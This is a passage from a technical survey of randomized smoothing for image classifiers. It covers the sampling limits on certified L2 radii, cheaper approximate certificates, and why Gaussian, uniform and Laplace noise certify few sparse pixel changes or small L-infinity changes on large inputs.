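If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit on p is about 0.989. For σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 1.145, compared with 1.163 if p were known to be exactly 0.99. The procedure assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to one rival class, which Cohen and colleagues found to be approximately true in most cases. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also estimates the rival classes' probabilities, using confidence intervals designed for several classes at once.

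Predicting a class without certifying it takes far fewer noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies per image and abstained on 12% of images, which fell to 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can exploit abstention, because a change slightly shorter than the certified radius may bring the vote close to even. The classifier then often declines to answer, although the winning class stays the same.

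### The ceiling on the radius

Even if f returns A on every possible input, sampling cannot prove it. When all n copies agree, the lower limit is the value of p at which such a run has probability α. That gives pⁿ = α, so p = α^(1/n) and

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the lower limit is 0.99993 and the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ. This maximum grows very slowly with the number of copies. A radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 copies, and 5σ requires about 24 million.

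The ceiling is visible in Cohen and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10, which give certified accuracy at several L2 radii:

| σ | Ceiling | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

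More noise raises the ceiling but makes the images harder to recognize, so accuracy at small radii falls.

Part of the ceiling comes from the Clopper-Pearson method, which is stricter than its stated confidence level requires. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives a version that draws an extra random number W between 0 and 1 and has an error rate of exactly α. When all samples agree and W exceeds α, the lower limit rises to (α/W)^(1/n). The gain is usually small. At W = 0.5 the ceiling rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ, and only about 2% of draws raise it to 4σ.

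### Cutting the cost

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on a single graphics card. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at that rate would take more than 1,500 hours.

The simplest saving is to draw fewer samples and accept a smaller radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, approximate the expected radius as

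$$R_n\approx\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(p-z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\right),$$

where z_α is 3.09 for 99.9% confidence. They find that 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly shrink the radius by about 20%. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 lowers the radius from about 1.15 to 1.03. The ceiling suffers more, and drops from 3.81σ to 2.46σ.

Sampling can also stop early if the goal is only to check whether an input is robust at one chosen radius, since a few samples may be enough. Checking an ordinary confidence interval repeatedly would add a chance of error each time, so Voráček uses confidence sequences, whose intervals are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − α. One construction updates the interval only when the number of samples reaches a power of two, 2ᵏ, and allows an error probability of α/(k(k+1)) at that step. These probabilities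 sum to α over all k ≥ 1. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, a confidence-sequence method from Voráček's paper cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. With noise in training, certified accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary smoothing at every radius tested.

Faster methods lose part of the guarantee. Lin and colleagues treat the network as linear near the input, estimate how noise would affect its outputs, and sample from that estimate instead of running the network again. This takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, but the lower bound applies to the approximation, not to the smoothed classifier. For a network trained without noise, they report 85.4% certified accuracy at radius zero, where direct sampling gave the 8.4% mentioned earlier. If both figures describe the same network, the approximation is badly wrong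 for most images, and its radii do not certify the smoothed classifier covered by Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the result of the vote from the clean image. They then subtract a safety margin, found using held-out images, from each predicted probability. One run of the second network replaces 10,000 runs of the classifier, and certified accuracy at radius zero stays within 0.84 percentage points of the accuracy obtained by sampling. Because the second network must first be prepared, the method saves computation overall only after roughly 50,000 to 100,000 inputs. However, their main comparison allows a 25% chance of error, far more than the usual 0.1%. The margin also holds only on average over inputs that resemble the held-out images.

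### Proxy certificates

Another method makes a similar trade but allows for attacked inputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a proxy test that takes little compute. The test runs the network once on a noisy copy of the input and accepts the input if the score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold λ.

To set λ, they run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 clean, unlabelled inputs. An approval can be false only if the full certificate fails, so they count the inputs that the proxy approves without a full certificate. With M calibration inputs, m(λ) such approvals and a tolerated rate q of false approvals, they choose the lowest λ that satisfies

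$$\frac{1+m(\lambda)}{M+1}\le\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)-\frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

The right-hand side is the formula from the half-space argument. The proxy's decision depends on Gaussian noise, so an attack of length R can raise its approval rate only by a limited amount, and a stricter limit on the rate for clean inputs compensates for the increase. For q = 5%, σ = 0.5 and R = 0.14, the limit is 2.7%. For R = 0.75, it is 0.08%. 500 calibration inputs are too few to meet this limit even if the proxy approves none of them, since 1/501 is 0.2%.

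On ImageNet at radius 0.14, full smoothing with 2,000 copies certified 70.1% of images, and the proxy approved 56.1%. At radius 0.5, the rates were 54.7% and 29.0%. The proxy takes one run of the network, plus 50 to choose the class. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested a fallback mode that runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. At radius 0.14, this mode approved 72.4% of images and took 829 runs on average. The extra 2.3 percentage points over full smoothing come from images that the proxy approved but the full certificate would have rejected.

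The 5% limit is an average over inputs and calibration sets, so some classes of image can have a higher rate of false approvals. The limit also counts false approvals as a share of all inputs, so with 56% of inputs approved, up to 9% of the approvals could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the proxy for tasks that can tolerate these errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

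*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even ordinary smoothing's 0.1% chance of error is too high for uses that tolerate no errors. It instead builds networks with a fixed limit on how fast their outputs can change, which gives a deterministic L2 certificate from a single run. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' comparison, the largest such network reached 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.14, while smoothing reached 56.1% with a different network.

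## Why does an L2 certificate say so little about sparse changes?

An L2 certificate with radius R covers a sparse change only if the change has L2 length below R, so its value against a sparse attacker depends on how far the attacker can move each coordinate. If values are unbounded, a change to one coordinate can exceed any radius, and the certificate does not cover even a budget of r = 1. If values lie between 0 and 1, it covers a few changed coordinates. Both statements are theorems that hold however good the classifier is. Gaussian smoothing also loses accuracy because it guards against changes to all coordinates at once, but only experiments can show how much.

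### Values without limits

Levine and Feizi explain that smoothing works when the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. A noisy copy of the original input could then almost as easily have come from the altered one, so the classifier's votes on the two inputs cannot differ by much. An attacker who can change a value without limit can always make the change larger than the noise.

Total variation distance makes this precise. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the certifier adds noise from any fixed distribution, Gaussian or not, and the attacker adds t to the first coordinate. As t grows, the total variation distance between the noisy copies of the two inputs tends to 1:

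1. Let ε₁ be the noise on the first coordinate. Pick a small η > 0 and a number M so large that |ε₁| ≤ M with probability at least 1 − η. Every distribution has such an M.
2. Let E be the event that the first coordinate of a noisy copy is at most x₁ + M. Copies of the original input land in E with probability at least 1 − η.
3. After the attack, the first coordinate of a copy is x₁ + t + ε₁. If t > 2M, this is at most x₁ + M only when ε₁ < −M, which has probability at most η.
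4. The two probabilities of E differ by at least 1 − 2η, and η can be arbitrarily small.

This rules out a certificate for even one changed coordinate. The certificate uses only the fact that the base classifier returns class A with some probability p < 1. Choose η smaller than both 1 − p and one half. Noisy copies of the original input then land in E with probability above p, so some base classifier returns A only inside E, with total probability exactly p. After the attack, it returns A with probability at most η, and A loses the vote. This classifier is consistent with the information the certificate uses, so it cannot be ruled out. The argument fails only at p = 1, which no finite sample can establish.

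For Gaussian noise, the total variation distance is 2Φ(t/2σ) − 1, and the lowest possible probability of A after the attack is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ), from the half-space argument. For the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, these give:

| Shift of one coordinate | Total variation distance | Lowest possible probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.383 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.683 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.954 | 4.7% |
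| 3 | 0.997 | 0.01% |

Raising σ only postpones the collapse, because the attacker can scale up the shift by the same factor.

The theorem does not imply that every smoothed classifier is fragile. A classifier that ignores the first coordinate is unaffected by any change to it, but a certificate based only on p cannot distinguish that classifier from one that depends entirely on the first coordinate. The theorem also does not apply to smoothing that replaces or hides values. Under those schemes, the noisy copy often omits the altered value, in which case the value's size makes no difference.

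Clipping each value to a fixed range before adding noise limits how much an attacker can change it. This doesn't affect pixels, which already have a fixed range, but it can make tabular data much harder to classify. Suppose a defender clips incomes at $1 million and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. Incomes of $30,000 and $60,000 are then 0.03 apart, while noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation equivalent to $500,000. Clipping at $100,000 would separate the two incomes better, but the classifier could no longer distinguish between incomes above that.

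### Values between 0 and 1

If every value lies between 0 and 1, no coordinate can move by more than 1. An attacker who changes r coordinates can therefore move the input by at most

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i}\delta_i^2}\le\sqrt{r}.$$

A colour pixel has three channel values, so changing r colour pixels can move the input by an L2 distance of up to √(3r). An L2 certificate of radius R covers any change to r grey pixels if r < R², and any change to r colour pixels if 3r < R².

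In the running example, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 gave a radius of 1.16. That covers an arbitrary change to one grey pixel but not to one colour pixel, which can have an L2 norm of √3, or about 1.73. Covering ten grey pixels would require a radius above 3.16, and ten colour pixels a radius above 5.47.

The sampling ceiling on the radius, 3.81σ for 100,000 noisy copies, therefore also limits the number of pixels:

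| σ | Largest possible L2 radius | Grey pixels covered | Colour pixels covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.81 | 14 | 4 |
| 2 | 7.62 | 58 | 19 |

The number of pixels the certificate can cover grows with the square of σ, the standard deviation of the noise. But at σ = 1, which is the full distance from black to white, few base classifiers answer consistently enough to come near that maximum.

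Lee and colleagues point out that no proof can improve the converted certificate if the certifier knows nothing about the base classifier except p. If an image has r black values, turning them all white moves it by exactly √r. Whenever √r exceeds R, the half-space classifier that Cohen and colleagues constructed is consistent with the observed p but changes its answer under that attack.

The conversion does leave some room when an image has few extreme values. A value of 0.5 can move by only 0.5 in either direction, and in general the value x_i can move by at most m_i = max(x_i, 1 − x_i). If m₍₁₎ ≥ m₍₂₎ ≥ … are these limits in descending order, the longest attack on r coordinates has length

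$$\sqrt{m_{(1)}^2+m_{(2)}^2+\dots+m_{(r)}^2}.$$

For colour pixels, the certifier sums the squared limits of the three channels at each pixel and takes the r largest totals. Because a channel's value can have more room to move in one direction than the other, the convex set that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen derived for sparse attacks is asymmetric around the input.

For a uniformly mid-grey image, each squared limit is 0.25, so the radius of 1.16 covers five grey pixels instead of one, or one colour pixel instead of none. If all values lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the squared limits are at most 0.64, and the radius covers two grey pixels but not necessarily a colour pixel. But the attacker will choose the pixels with the most room to change. If an image has r black or white pixels, the refinement does not help against an attacker who can change r pixels, however many mid-range pixels the image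 has. MNIST digits have large black backgrounds, so the refinement rarely helps on them.

### The price of covering dense changes

An L2 ball includes changes to every coordinate at once, which a sparse attacker cannot make. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 colour values. An L2 certificate that covers any change to one pixel needs a radius above √3. The ball then also contains images in which every value has moved by √3/√3072 = 1/32, or about 8/255, which is the usual budget for L-infinity adversarial training on CIFAR-10. A certificate that covers any change to five pixels must also cover a shift of nearly 18/255 in every value.

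The certificate from Gaussian smoothing has the same radius in every direction, so it cannot trade protection against dense changes for more protection against sparse ones. The noise behind the certificate corrupts all 50,176 pixels of an ImageNet photograph, even if an attacker changes only five.

Adding more noise lowers accuracy on unattacked images. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, smoothed classifiers reached 67% accuracy at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. Levine and Feizi report that the same type of network, a ResNet-50, reaches 76% without smoothing. At σ = 0.25 the ceiling rules out a certificate for an arbitrary change to any pixel, so covering colour pixels requires one of the less accurate classifiers.

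*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt et al., 2023) identifies the same waste and proposes a way to reduce it. The method picks each pixel with a fixed probability, adds noise only to the picked pixels, and marks them in an extra channel that the classifier can read. The proof relies on the draws in which every attacked pixel received noise. In all other draws, the classifier sees at least one altered pixel without noise, so the certifier has to assume it answers wrongly. If the method picks each pixel with probability 0.9 and the attacker changes two, 81% of draws remain useful. In experiments on images and graphs, this gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than adding noise to the whole input.

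Scholten and colleagues limit both the number of changed pixels and the total size of the change. With Gaussian noise, their method needs the limit on size. The noise is added to a random subset of coordinates but still comes from a fixed distribution, so a large enough shift of one coordinate defeats this method too.

### Black-and-white digits: the same votes, two proofs

Lee and colleagues compared Gaussian smoothing with random replacement, which keeps each value with a fixed probability and otherwise substitutes a random other value. They used MNIST digits after turning every pixel fully black or fully white. On such images, the mid-range refinement cannot help the Gaussian side. The table gives certified accuracy for r changed pixels:

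| Noise in the network's inputs | Proof | r = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Replacement | 92.1% | 77.4% | 53.9% | 52.4% | 35.7% | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| Replacement | Gaussian | 83.0% | 55.7% | 27.2% | 11.9% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | 88.4% | 70.1% | 46.4% | 25.2% | 7.8% | 0% | 0% |

The top two rows describe the same smoothed classifier. Adding Gaussian noise to a black or white pixel and then rounding it to black or white flips the pixel with a fixed probability, which is what random replacement does to data with two values. Either proof therefore applies to the same votes. The Gaussian proof must also cover base classifiers that use the noisy values before rounding, while the replacement proof covers only those that take the rounded image as input. The worst case over a smaller set of classifiers cannot be worse, so the replacement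 proof is always at least as strong.

Lee and colleagues kept each pixel with probability 80%. At that setting, the replacement proof covers one changed pixel when p exceeds 87.5%, while the Gaussian proof requires more than 95.4%. At r = 4, the two proofs differ by 40.5 percentage points on the same classifier, even though Lee and colleagues chose the setting to maximize the average radius under the Gaussian proof.

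Training a network directly on Gaussian noise, as in the bottom row, recovers part of the loss because the network receives the unrounded values and can use more of the information in them. Its median certified radius is still 2 pixels, versus 4 for random replacement. Both Gaussian rows fall to zero at r = 6 because of the sampling ceiling. A keep probability of 80% corresponds to σ = 0.594, at which the ceiling limits the L2 radius to 2.26, and a six-pixel change has an L2 length of √6 = 2.45.

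An exhaustive search shows how much of the shortfall comes from the proofs. Lee and colleagues tried every possible attack on one or two pixels and found the smoothed classifier correct and robust on 95.4% of images for one pixel and 92.6% for two. For two pixels, the Gaussian proof certified only 55.7% and the replacement proof 77.4%. Both fall well short of 92.6% because both assume the worst base classifier that fits the votes. Larger budgets quickly become impractical to search, since there are already 306,936 ways to flip two of 784 pixels.

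### Photographs

On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues counted channel values, so r = 3 is equivalent to one whole pixel for the Gaussian certificate. They report the best noise setting for each budget:

| Channel values changed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 53.8% | 39.4% | 33.8% | 27.4% | 23.4% | 19.0% | 17.6% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 37.2% | 29.2% | 22.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 15.4% | 13.8% |

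The Gaussian row is in effect the L2 curve read at a radius of √r, where r is the number of changed channel values. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 1 and 19% at a radius of 2, in line with the entries for one and four values. The advantage of random replacement over Gaussian smoothing shrinks from 16.6 percentage points at one value to 3.8 at seven, so a proof designed for L0 distance does not by itself give large guarantees on photographs.

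A much larger gap appears in Jia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations*. They used random ablation, which hides all but a few randomly chosen pixels, and compared it with both kinds of noise on 500 test images from each collection. All budgets are in whole colour pixels:

| Images | Method | 1 pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
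|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian smoothing | 11.8% | 5.6% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random replacement | 18.8% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random ablation | 74.6% | 71.8% | 69.0% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet | Gaussian smoothing | 22.6% | 15.2% | 12.0% | 8.8% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Random replacement | 33.8% | 19.6% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| ImageNet | Random ablation | 63.4% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 61.6% | 60.8% |

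Jia and colleagues took the best result over five noise levels at each pixel budget for Gaussian smoothing and random replacement. Random ablation had to use one setting per dataset, which put it at a disadvantage, but it still certified more than six times as many CIFAR-10 images as Gaussian smoothing at one pixel. Random replacement did worse than converted Gaussian certificates at two and three pixels on CIFAR-10 and at three pixels on ImageNet.

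The drop from 8.8% to zero on ImageNet comes from the sampling ceiling. A change to five colour pixels can have an L2 length of √15 = 3.87, but the largest noise level that Jia and colleagues tried, σ = 1, allows a radius of at most 3.81 with 100,000 copies. Covering five pixels at that noise level would require a lower bound on p above 99.9946%, and the bound from 100,000 unanimous votes is only 99.9931%. Increasing σ to 1.02 or drawing about 129,000 copies would have raised the ceiling just above 3.87. The zero therefore depends on the experimental settings, but the 8.8% at four pixels suggests that certified accuracy at five would have been low even with a higher ceiling.

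On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at four pixels is zero even though a change of that size has length √12 = 3.46, which is below the ceiling at σ = 1. Certifying an image at that length requires that at most 11 of the 100,000 noisy copies disagree with the winning class, and none of the 500 test images met that requirement with the correct class.

Gaussian smoothing does better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 only ten. Image size is a likely reason. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise before they become unrecognizable. Averaging each block of s × s pixels into one divides the standard deviation of the noise by s, so an image enlarged s times in each direction could tolerate s times as much noise. The certified L2 radius would then also grow by a factor of s, and the number of pixels it covers would grow by a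 factor of s². In this ideal case, the certificate covers a constant share of the image's pixels. Unlike an enlarged copy, a real high-resolution photograph may have fine detail that the classifier needs and the noise destroys.

The gap is also wide for a weaker guarantee. Jia and colleagues tested a guarantee that the correct class stays among the classifier's three most frequent answers. With five pixels changed in each ImageNet image, a Gaussian certificate of this type covered 9.0% of images and random ablation covered 69.2%. The Gaussian certificate covers some images because the correct class can fall behind two others without breaking the guarantee, which raises the limit on what can be certified.

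These results come from networks trained between 2019 and 2022. Better networks would raise the Gaussian percentages, but they would not change the limit on what an L2 certificate can cover. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, no network can obtain an L2 certificate for two colour pixels on an image that has two fully black or white pixels. On data without value limits, no network can obtain one for even a single changed coordinate, however many copies are used.

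## Would another kind of added noise do better?

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give natural guarantees for distances other than L2. This is true for L1, where uniform noise and Laplace noise both have simple certificates that convert into guarantees for a few changed values. For L-infinity, several groups proved in 2020 that changing the noise helps very little on large inputs. The comparison below assumes values between 0 and 1, because without limits a sparse attacker can change a value by more than any fixed distribution of added noise can mask.

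### Uniform and Laplace noise

The Gaussian proof finds the worst base classifier by ranking noisy copies according to a ratio of two densities. The same method works for other noise, but the ratio changes, and so does the shape of the worst region.

Uniform noise adds an independent random number between −γ and γ to each coordinate. The noisy copies then fill a cube of side 2γ centred on the input, and an attack δ slides the cube. The old and new cubes share a fraction

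$$\prod_{i=1}^{d}\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{|\delta_i|}{2\gamma}\right)$$

of their volume. In the worst case, the base classifier returns A throughout the part that the attack leaves behind and never in the part that it adds, so the probability of A falls by the whole fraction lost. If the attacker moves one coordinate by t, the loss is t/2γ, and A keeps its majority as long as t is below

$$R_1=\gamma(2p-1).$$

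Splitting t among several coordinates never increases the loss, so this is the L1 radius, as Lee and colleagues showed.

Laplace noise has density proportional to exp(−|z|/λ), with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Teng and colleagues derived its L1 radius, −λ ln(2(1 − p)). *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives a single rule that covers all three kinds of noise. If the noise is independent across coordinates, with density proportional to exp(−φ(z)) for an even, convex function φ, then the largest provable L1 radius is the value that noise on one coordinate stays below with probability p. For Gaussian noise this is σΦ⁻¹(p), which equals the L2 radius.

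Uniform noise has standard deviation γ/√3 and Laplace noise λ√2. With both set to 1, the L1 radii are:

| Noise | p = 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.35 | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Laplace | 0.16 | 1.14 | 2.77 | 4.39 |

Uniform noise is best when the vote is close, and Laplace noise is best when it is nearly unanimous. Yang and colleagues explain the first case geometrically. When a solid shape slides a short distance, the volume it leaves behind is that distance times the area of the shape's shadow in the direction of the slide. Among shapes of equal volume, a cube minimizes this volume against L1 attacks and a ball minimizes it against L2 attacks.

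### How many changed values do these radii cover?

If every input value lies between 0 and 1, changing r of them moves the input by an L1 distance of at most r and an L2 distance of at most √r. At σ = 1 and p = 0.99, uniform noise therefore certifies against one arbitrary change and Laplace noise against two. Gaussian noise certifies against two changes through its L1 radius but five through its L2 radius of 2.33, because 2.33² is about 5.4.

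The L1 conversion is loose because the worst attack in an L1 ball puts the whole change on one coordinate, and a value confined to [0, 1] cannot move by 2.77. A direct analysis would consider r shifts of at most 1 each. For uniform noise, the overlap formula shows that two changed values leave a fraction (1 − 1/(2√3))² = 0.506 of the cube, so certifying them requires p above 0.994. The L1 radius for uniform noise could not cover two values at any p, but at p = 0.99 the direct certificate still covers only one.

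For Laplace noise, Lee and colleagues' general rule applies. When a value moves from 0 to 1, the density ratio depends only on the noisy value after clipping it to [0, 1], so the worst classifier ranks copies by the sum of r clipped values. Working this out at σ = 1 gives these requirements:

| Values changed | Laplace, through L1 | Laplace, directly | Gaussian, through L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.841 |
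| 2 | 0.970 | 0.958 | 0.921 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.980 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.977 |

At p = 0.99, the direct analysis raises Laplace noise's count from two to four, one less than the Gaussian count. No one appears to have published such an analysis for either kind of noise. Blum, Dick and colleagues derive the overlap formula in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020), but apply it only to L-infinity.

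The ranking of Gaussian and Laplace noise can change when less noise is added. At σ = 0.25 with 100,000 noisy copies, the sampling ceiling keeps Gaussian noise from covering even one arbitrary change. Laplace noise can reach an L1 radius of 1.57, which is enough to cover one such change.

Yang and colleagues' experiments are also kinder to uniform noise than the example at p = 0.99. Their certified accuracy at L1 radius r doubles as certified accuracy for r changed channel values. On ImageNet it compares as follows with the converted Gaussian certificates that Lee and colleagues report:

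| Channel values changed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, through L2 | 37.2% | 29.2% | 22.6% | 19.4% |
| Laplace, through L1 | 40% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| Uniform, through L1 | 49% | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Uniform with stability training | 55% | 48% | 43% | 39% |

Stability training penalizes a network when noise changes its output. With this training, uniform noise even exceeds Lee and colleagues' figures for random replacement at all four budgets.

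The shape of the noise explains only part of this lead. To cover r values, uniform noise needs p above 1/2 + r/(2√3σ), while Gaussian noise needs p above Φ(√r/σ). At the same σ, the Gaussian requirement is always lower for two or more values. The rest of the lead must come from differences in training, in the amount of noise, or in how accurately the networks classify under each kind. Covering four values with uniform noise requires γ above 4, and so σ above 2.3, whereas Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers use σ of at most 1. Gaussian classifiers trained with as much noise might close the gap. For a whole colour pixel, which needs an L1 radius of 3, the best uniform result is 43%, compared with 63.4% for random ablation in Jia and colleagues' tests.

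A different modification keeps Gaussian noise but discards noisy copies that are not valid images. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that the usual L2 formula still holds if the set of valid inputs is convex and p is measured among the copies kept. The range [0, 1]^d is convex, so the formula still holds when copies outside it are discarded, but the conversion from an L2 radius to a number of changed values stays the same. Other filters can break the formula. In one of their examples, a filter keeps only copies that the network labels with more than 90% confidence, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19 at an input whose label changes 0.10 away.

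### The limits for norms above 2

L1, L2 and L-infinity belong to a family of norms,

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_q=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\delta_i|^q\Big)^{1/q},$$

with L-infinity as the limit when q grows. (Papers usually call the index p, which would clash with the top-class probability.) For q above 2, an attack of L_q size ε can have L2 length ε·d^(1/2 − 1/q), so a Gaussian certificate of L2 radius R gives an L_q radius of R·d^(1/q − 1/2). An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528 channel values, and √d is 388. At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the L2 radius of 1.16 becomes an L-infinity radius of 0.003, or about three quarters of one brightness level out of 255.

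Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, show that other noise can improve on this only by a factor that does not depend on d. They assume that every coordinate receives independent noise from the same symmetric distribution, with a continuous range of values and standard deviation σ, and that the certificate uses only the probabilities of the top two classes. With two classes, their proof runs as follows:

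1. Take a base classifier that adds up all the coordinates of the noise and returns A if the sum is at most s, where s is chosen so that this happens with probability p.
2. The sum has standard deviation σ√d, because independent noise partly cancels. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, then gives s ≤ σ√d/√(2(1 − p)).
3. The attacker shifts every coordinate by ε. These shifts do not cancel, so the sum moves by dε, and A loses its majority once dε exceeds s.

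The L-infinity radius is therefore at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2d(1-p)}}.$$

For the ImageNet example this is 0.009, or 2.3 brightness levels. Certifying 8 levels at p = 0.99 would need σ of at least 1.72, well beyond the distance from black to white. The bound is loose when p is very close to 1, but Kumar and colleagues prove a sharper one for generalized Gaussian noise, a family that includes Laplace and uniform noise. As p approaches 1, the sharper bound stays within a constant factor of the ordinary Gaussian certificate.

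Uniform noise performs much worse than these bounds require. If every coordinate shifts by ε, the noise cubes around the original and shifted inputs share only (1 − ε/2γ)^d of their volume. Lee and colleagues' exact L-infinity radius is 2γ − 2γ(1.5 − p)^(1/d), which is about 0.002 of a brightness level in the same example.

A different noise shape could still help if networks classified images better under it. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and found that, for a given σ, the shape had almost no effect on p. They also tested whether larger images make up for the loss by tolerating more noise. Larger versions of the same CIFAR-10 images did, but from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet the L2 radius barely rose, so the L-infinity radius shrank nearly as fast as the formula predicts.

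Blum and colleagues drop the assumption of independent noise. They allow any distribution of added noise, but require the guarantee to hold for every base classifier whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than a gap g. If some allowed attack made the total variation distance between the two noise distributions larger than g, a base classifier could exploit the difference and break the guarantee. The noise must therefore look nearly the same after every allowed shift, so it has to be spread widely in the direction of that shift. For L-infinity, the attacker can move along at least d/2 mutually perpendicular diagonals, each with length proportional to ε√d. Adding up the spread that these directions require gives an average variance per coordinate of at least

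$$\frac{\varepsilon^2 d}{800}\cdot\frac{1-g}{g^2}.$$

With ε = 8/255 on ImageNet and a gap of 0.1 (55% against 45%), the standard deviation must be at least 4.1. With a gap of 0.98, the same formula gives a minimum of only 0.06, so the bound is weak for inputs with near-unanimous votes. Blum and colleagues also show that the required variance grows in proportion to d for 99% of coordinates, by repeatedly removing the coordinate with the most noise and reapplying the argument.

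Yang and colleagues also let the distribution of noisy copies change arbitrarily from one input to another. They assume that a vote of 1/2 + s guarantees the answer within distance ε, and that some base classifier can still tell apart any two inputs at distance 1 or more, with probabilities that differ by at least ℓ. Smoothing then maps inputs to probability distributions whose total variation distances roughly match the distances between the inputs. For L-infinity, any such map must distort distances heavily. If d steps of length 1, one along each axis, are given random signs, their sum always has L-infinity size 1, whereas the geometry of total variation requires a typical size of order √d. So if s/ℓ is below a fixed constant, ε can be at most a constant times 1/√d. For ImageNet, 1/√d is two thirds of a brightness level, but the theorem does not specify the constant, so it gives a rate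 of decline and not a numerical limit.

Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and Limitations of Randomized Smoothing for Robustness Guarantees*, gives another negative result, that the certifiable radius vanishes as q increases. According to Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, the result covers distributions that keep one shape and change only in position and scale. The argument uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how easily samples reveal which of two distributions they came from. Ettedgui and colleagues note that this makes the bound loose, but it still shows the effect of dimension. KL divergence adds up over independent coordinates, so shifting each of d coordinates by ε under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives a divergence of dε²/(2σ²). On ImageNet, with ε = 8/255 and σ = 0.5, this is 296.

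### Many small changes or a few large ones

Changing one value from black to white under the same noise gives a KL divergence of only 2, whether the image has 3,072 values or 150,528. A sparse attacker's strength comes from the size of each change and does not depend on the dimension d, whereas an L-infinity attacker gains strength as d grows by changing every coordinate slightly.

The L0 problem is separate from the dimension limits, as an input with a single coordinate shows. L1, L2 and L-infinity distances are then identical, and the dimension limits impose no restriction. But if that coordinate has no range limit, an attacker with an L0 budget of one can defeat any fixed distribution of added noise. The factor d^(1/q − 1/2) does not apply at q = 0 because L0 is not a norm. Doubling a change doubles its size under every norm but leaves the number of changed coordinates the same. Extending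 the factor to q = 0 anyway would suggest that sparse robustness gets easier as inputs grow. Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude L0 attacks from their theorem.

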